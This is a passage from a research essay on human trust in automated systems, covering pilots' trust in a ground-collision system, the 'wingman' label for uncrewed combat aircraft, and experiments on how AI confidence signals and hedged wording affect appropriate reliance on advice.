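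If that reading of the activation rate is right, about two thirds of pilots had never felt the system take over even in the third year, yet nearly all of them trusted it. They were relying on other pilots' accounts of its record. Those accounts were easy to pass on because it is clear when the system has kept an aircraft from hitting the ground.

The surveys can't show how much of the change came from the saves. Over the same period, pilot training began to cover the system, pilots used a related feature that let them trigger the recovery themselves, and engineers were preparing a fix for the remaining nuisance activations. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and those who lost interest may have been the ones who disliked the system. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who expected the system to always step in might fly more aggressively. Still, its designers expected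 it to prevent up to 98% of crashes of the kind seen in the past, so high trust was largely deserved.

These pilots came to trust a machine that controlled their aircraft without anyone calling it a wingman, so the word isn't necessary for trust. It might still help trust develop faster or lead pilots to trust different things.

Such a record will be harder to build for an uncrewed wingman. If a CCA flies 60 missions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. If those missions cover ten tasks, with six flights each, the failure rate for any one task could be as high as 39%. Auto-GCAS has one task, so every activation adds to the same record. Good judgement is also less visible than a save, because other pilots may never find out whether a drone was right not to fire.

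### Familiar doctrine against borrowed expectations

The best argument for calling the drone a "wingman" is that pilots already know how to work with a wingman. They have procedures for who leads, where each aircraft flies and who attacks which target. A pilot who thinks of the drone as a wingman can apply these procedures and give it orders such as "cover the north side" without learning new terms. For pilots who worry about extra workload, this could matter more than any effect on trust.

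Calling the aircraft a wingman may also lead pilots to check it as they would a human wingman. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, aircrew continuously assess their fellow aviators and their aircraft for signs of predictable performance. Leaders base their trust in a new wingman on how the newcomer flies rather than on the title, and they give difficult jobs to wingmen who have handled easier ones. If pilots take "wingman" to mean a junior pilot who needs watching, the word may even lower their expectations of the aircraft.

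The same doctrine includes assumptions that don't fit a machine. A leader who loses contact with a human wingman can guess what the wingman will do, because the wingman has had the same training and wants to survive. A drone may do something no human would. Scielzo and Lin expect pilots to react badly if an aircraft meant to act like a human teammate falls short. They think pilots may distrust and micromanage it, which would add to their workload and defeat the purpose of an autonomous aircraft. Pilots who don't notice the shortfall face the problem of hidden limits that critics of team language describe.

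Pilots also learn never to abandon a wingman. If they felt the same way about a drone, they might hesitate to send it into danger or might risk themselves to protect it, even though its owners bought it partly because it is expendable. There are stories of soldiers feeling this way about bomb-disposal robots. One ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, and another had tears in his eyes as he brought in a broken robot called Scooby-Doo. But these soldiers had worked beside the robots, and they became attached without any official label. The interviewed fighter pilots, who hadn't yet flown with an autonomous wingman and so had no reason to be fond of one, listed sending it against especially dangerous targets as one of its advantages.

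### Pilots as handlers

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026) that people who operate opaque and partly unpredictable military AI should instead think of themselves as its handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs.

Wood points out that a handler trusts a dog without knowing how its brain works. The handler has trained with the dog, has seen it make mistakes and can sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood thinks operators could learn to trust AI in the same way, by taking part in its training, trying to trick or break it, and helping to work out what went wrong after a mission. The operator would decide when to let the system act and would answer for the result, much as a dog's handler answers for taking off the muzzle.

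Comparing the pilot and aircraft to a handler and dog addresses the main weakness of "wingman". People don't expect a dog to understand the laws of war, so the word "handler" makes clear that the person has to supply the judgement. The comparison also gives the operator a reason to look for the machine's limits before a mission.

Wood discusses several differences between dogs and drones. A dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog, while a fault in shared software can affect many aircraft at once. A dog may make mistakes when it is afraid or excited, but a nervous dog gives its handler some warning. An AI may fail because of bad training data or enemy jamming, and neither gives that kind of warning. Handlers also grow fond of their dogs, and Wood retells the stories about the bomb-disposal robots as a warning about such attachment. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that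 can move from one aircraft to another, so that losing an aircraft would not mean losing the partner. The US Air Force's separate contracts for aircraft and software might make this possible.

Familiarity may be harder to acquire than the proposal assumes. A dog handler works with one dog for years, whereas a fighter pilot may direct four aircraft while flying a fifth, and engineers can change the software overnight, as they did with the X-62A. After such a change, a pilot's sense of when the aircraft is about to fail could be out of date without the pilot knowing. Wood concedes that pet owners, who know their animals well, aren't always better at predicting the animals' behavior. He offers the proposal as a sketch and has not tested it.

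Wood's alternative also keeps the teammate framing. He wants handlers to see the AI as a teammate rather than a tool, whether or not it is really an agent, because he thinks people are careless with things they regard as tools. He changes the teammate's rank, placing it clearly below a human's.

### An experiment that varies only the word

A direct test would put pilots in a simulator with the same four CCAs running the same software, changing only what the briefing calls the aircraft. A third of the pilots would hear "wingman", a third "uncrewed weapons carrier" and a third "aircraft under your control as its handler". The briefing would leave out one real limitation for the pilots to discover, such as trouble telling fishing boats from patrol boats.

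Before flying, pilots would say what they expected the aircraft to do in situations the briefing hadn't covered, to show whether "wingman" leads them to assume it has judgement. During the missions, some recommendations would be wrong, and the researchers would count how many right and wrong ones each pilot accepted and how often pilots checked the raw sensor readings. To measure reluctance to sacrifice the aircraft, they could offer a target that either the pilot or a CCA could attack, and vary the CCA's chance of being shot down. The aircraft would need the same authority to act in every group.

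Each pilot could hear only one of the words, because anyone who heard two would guess the study's purpose. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups requires about 63 pilots per group, or 189 for all three. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the same 80% chance requires about 175 per group. The largest of the Auto-GCAS surveys reached 142 pilots. Students would be poor substitutes for pilots, because only people who have flown with a wingman associate the word with its doctrine.

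## What brings trust into line with what the machine can do?

F-16 pilots came to trust their ground-collision system as its errors became rarer and stories spread about the crashes it had prevented. Carter and colleagues think a good track record is only part of what people need. In their model, trust becomes calibrated when people learn to predict a machine's errors. They define trust as a person's confidence in making those predictions, or in not being surprised.

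A screener who knows only that the baggage program is right 95% of the time will be surprised by every mistake, and her trust may collapse after a few. If she knows the mistakes come from blurred images, she can expect them and check those bags herself. The model implies that a humanlike face or voice helps only if it helps her predict when the program will be wrong. A face might raise her expectations at first, but experience should soon correct them.

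### A voice that gives away its mistakes

Carter and colleagues tested this with 93 students (after excluding five), who identified 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope. An aid called SAM classified each ship as a warship or a merchant vessel and gave its heading as one of eight directions. Students either accepted both parts of the advice or entered their own answer, and immediately learned whether they were right. SAM was right half the time.

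Every version of SAM had a male name and voice. Some students saw a humanoid robot face, which a separate group had chosen from ten as the most competent and trustworthy. The others saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. SAM spoke in a flat tone, a tone that rose and fell at random, or a tone that fell when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the advice was wrong.

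| Version of SAM | d′ | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 4.93 |
| Humanlike face | 3.06 | 4.93 |
| Flat voice | 2.06 | 4.55 |
| Random tone | 2.16 | 4.90 |
| Meaningful tone | 4.54 | 5.39 |

The face made no clear difference to d′, the measure of how well people separate right from wrong advice, but the meaningful tone made a very large difference. Someone with a d′ of about 2.1 who makes both kinds of mistake equally often accepts 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice. At a d′ of 4.54, the figures are about 99% and 1%. Yet the trust questionnaire provided negligible evidence that students trusted the meaningful tone more than the random one.

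The effect is less impressive than its size suggests, because a student could have ignored the ships and scored almost perfectly by listening for a rising voice. No real system has such a signal, and if one did, its designers could use it to withhold the wrong answers. The students with the meaningful tone also had extra training in what it meant, and practised until they could tell the two inflections apart, so the experiment doesn't show that people would work out an unexplained tone for themselves.

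The result for the face is weak for a different reason. Students who saw the face rated SAM as no more humanlike than those who saw the lens. When 17 other people saw both images, they rated the face as much more humanlike, so it may only seem humanlike next to something that isn't. The random tone is better evidence for the model. Students did find it more humanlike than the flat voice, yet they were no better at judging the advice. (It is possible that the random tone also misled some of them and so cancelled out a benefit.)

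SAM's errors were also predictable without any tone. All the students heard beforehand that SAM worked well in clear conditions, performed poorly in haze and did even worse in fog, especially at long range. The published reliability figures imply that SAM was always right in clear weather and for nearby ships in haze, and always wrong in fog and for distant ships in haze. A student who worked out this rule could have matched the meaningful-tone group. A cruder rule is to accept everything in clear weather, reject everything in fog and guess in haze. It gives a d′ of 1.93, close to what students with the flat voice achieved.

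These students had an honest description of SAM's limits and feedback on 96 answers, but there was negligible evidence that they improved between the first 16 ships and the last 16. Students with the meaningful tone did improve. Knowing roughly where a machine fails seems to help people calibrate their trust somewhat, but a signal about the case in front of them helps much more. The experiment can't show how much the description helped, because every student heard it.

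### What makes a machine's confidence useful

Real systems can give imperfect signals of this kind by reporting how confident they are in each answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) distinguishes two qualities of these reports. Confidence is calibrated if the answers rated at 75% are right 75% of the time. It is sensitive if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to reject.

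Their formula gives the accuracy of a person who follows the AI only when its confidence suggests that it is likelier to be right than they are:

accuracy = *c*[θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + θ[1 − Φ(*r*)]

*r* = (logit *c* − logit θ) ÷ *d* − *d* ÷ 2

Here *c* is the person's accuracy alone, θ is the AI's accuracy, and *d* is how much more confident the AI is when right than when wrong, in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value, and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The first part of the formula covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they follow the AI and it is right.

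Suppose a person is right 70% of the time. One AI is right 75% of the time, but its confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are right. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence only 60% of the time. Another AI is right only 70% of the time, but its right answer has the higher confidence in 85% of such pairs. By the formula, the person reaches 76% accuracy with the first AI and 81% with the second. The less accurate AI is therefore the better adviser, provided that the person uses its confidence perfectly.

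Li and Steyvers had participants judge which colour of dot was most common in a three-second animation, with help from an AI. As predicted, with the AI's accuracy held constant, participants made better decisions when its confidence was more sensitive, meaning that it better distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers also found that language models vary widely in this sensitivity, and that more accurate models aren't always more sensitive.

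### Language models that admit to doubt

Language models tend to sound surer than they should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they systematically fail to represent their own uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this partly to training, in which the people who rate a model's answers often prefer those that sound confident, correct or not.

Three experiments tested ways to correct this impression, all using advice that was wrong about half the time. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", and for others, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

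In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people either a model's own estimates of its uncertainty or no estimates. The estimates were for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. Some of the advice came with a fixed reminder to verify it, some had uncertain words highlighted in red, and some gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer.

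The table shows how often people accepted the advice. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average. They are comparable only within an experiment, partly because Bo and colleagues counted only cases where people had first given a different answer.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***I’m Not Sure, But…*** | | | |
| No hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
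| "I'm not sure, but" | 90% | 52% | 1.24 |
| "It's not clear, but" | 89% | 60% | 0.96 |
| **Villavicencio and colleagues** | | | |
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 0.90 |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 |
| For each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 0.87 |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 1.02 |
| **Bo and colleagues** (logic questions) | | | |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
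| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Having the machine say "I'm not sure, but" before some answers looks like the most successful remedy, because people who saw these hedges accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw none, and just as many right ones. When an answer had no hedge, they accepted it 93% of the time if it was right and 56% if it was wrong. With a hedge, the figures were 89% and 48%. They could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both cases (d′ of about 1.3), so hedging a particular answer only made them less willing to accept it. Even on answers without a hedge, they did better than people who saw no hedges at all, perhaps because seeing a few had made them more cautious.

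Carter's model doesn't easily explain this, since random hedges carry no information about errors. A signal may also help by making people check more carefully. In this case, the AI lowered accuracy when it never hedged. People who used that version scored 64% overall, compared with 74% for people who never saw the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet. Those whose AI said "I'm not sure" scored 73%, but people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the AI again.

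Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays of an AI's uncertainty that are closer to what a company could build, with less encouraging results. None of the displays measurably improved accuracy or helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing uncertainty for each word made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for each step in a diagram of the AI's reasoning made them check less. They clicked on the AI's sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and also searched the web less. People may have taken the diagram as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. The model was often confident in its wrong answers, so its confidence was a far worse signal than SAM's tone.

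In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting and the implied answers mostly made people accept less advice. Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. That result could easily be due to chance, because it had a p-value of 0.04 among 12 comparisons, and no remedy improved the ratio when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. The session also took only about ten minutes, and people who saw the same reminder under every answer might stop noticing it after a month at work. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly.

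Raees and Papangelis also list showing an AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, though a single experiment supports that entry.

Contradictions in a model's explanations can help people notice its mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Explanations without contradictions are less helpful. According to a summary of the same research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A developer who removes the contradictions but leaves the errors could therefore make a model harder to judge. Contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more common in the wrong ones.

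### When accepting less is enough

A remedy that only lowers acceptance can still be worth having if the machine is bad enough. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for this:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*mH*

The person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*. *H* is how often people who were wrong accept correct advice, and *F* is how often people who were right accept incorrect advice.

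Suppose that people are right 60% of the time on their own, and a disclaimer lowers *H* from 80% to 70% and *F* from 50% to 37.5%. These invented figures leave d′ unchanged at 0.84. People's accuracy then rises from 61% to 63% if the machine is right half the time, but falls from 80% to 78% if the machine is right 80% of the time.

The three experiments on language models all used advice that was wrong about half the time, which favors remedies that make people more suspicious. The same remedies could do harm with a model that is usually right, whereas getting better at telling right advice from wrong would help with either kind of model.

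### Accuracy figures, practice and answering first

Telling people a machine's overall accuracy affects how much they rely on it, as it did for Dell'Acqua's recruiters, but does not help them with individual cases. Probabilities for individual cases are more useful. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, these probabilities improved accuracy when people had to decide every case themselves.

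Experience with a machine's failures should at least correct unrealistic expectations. Lucas and colleagues write that people with no experience of a machine commonly assume it is perfect until they see it make an error. But losing this blind faith lowers acceptance in general, and the students with the flat-voiced SAM saw dozens of errors without clearly getting better at predicting them. The experience also has to include the relevant failures. Many of the misunderstandings users had about "AutonoDrive" remained after they drove with it, probably because an ordinary drive doesn't show what a car does when another vehicle swerves into it.

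Raees and Papangelis rate *cognitive forcing*, designs that make people think before they accept advice, as improving appropriate reliance. The simplest version asks people for their own answer before showing them the advice. This isn't enough by itself. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those who saw plain advice still switched to it 56% of the time when it was wrong. For the veterinary radiologists, answering first lowered acceptance without improving discrimination.

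### A person who answers for the result

Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a human owner for every AI agent, but they didn't test this recommendation. In the 1996 desert survival experiment, students who expected to be evaluated only on their own work followed the computer less than those who expected a shared evaluation. Being solely responsible may make people accept less of a machine's advice, but the experiment can't show whether they would also get better at telling good advice from bad.

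Making people answerable for the result might bring their trust into line with what the machine can do, if it leads them to check the output and they are able to. A manager who must sign a budget can add up the columns. A screener who must answer for every missed weapon, but can't see what the program detects, may just open more bags. And in the smaller firms that Wiles and colleagues studied, the "AI employee" label shifted responsibility to the AI without making managers check any less well, so shifting it back might not make them check better.

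### Can a better label help?

A supervisor could call the program something between a "tool" and a "teammate". *What's in a Name?*, the 2026 paper on AI roles, includes "support" as an intermediate role. That word might suggest that the program helps without implying that it will make up for the screener's mistakes.

But "support", like "teammate", is the same for every bag, so the screener can't use it to tell which results are wrong. It might make her accept slightly more or fewer results. The findings on random hedges suggest that wording can also make people more careful in general, but those hedges expressed doubt, and "support" doesn't.

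A label can give users some information about a program's errors if it names the program's job instead of its relationship to them. A screener can tell from the label "gun and knife detector" that she has to look for explosives herself, while with "support" she has to guess what the program helps her with.

The supervisor could also keep the word "teammate" and say what the program can't do. Ibrahim and colleagues propose opening statements that set out a language model's goals and limits, though they don't test them. Two experiments come close to testing the combination. Carter's students worked with an aid that had a name and a voice, and all of them heard specific warnings about haze and fog. Holbrook and colleagues introduced their guessing robot as a partner, and it warned people that it could be wrong, yet people still reversed most of their decisions when it disagreed. A general warning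 may be too vague to act on, whereas people can act on a specific one such as "it can't see ships in fog". But neither experiment compared "teammate" with "tool" or included a group that got no warning.

A direct test would need four groups of screeners, one for each combination of the two words with and without the sentence "It does not detect explosives". If "teammate" makes screeners search fewer unflagged bags only when nobody has told them about explosives, the supervisor can keep the word and add the sentence. If it has the same effect even after they hear the sentence, the supervisor should drop the word.
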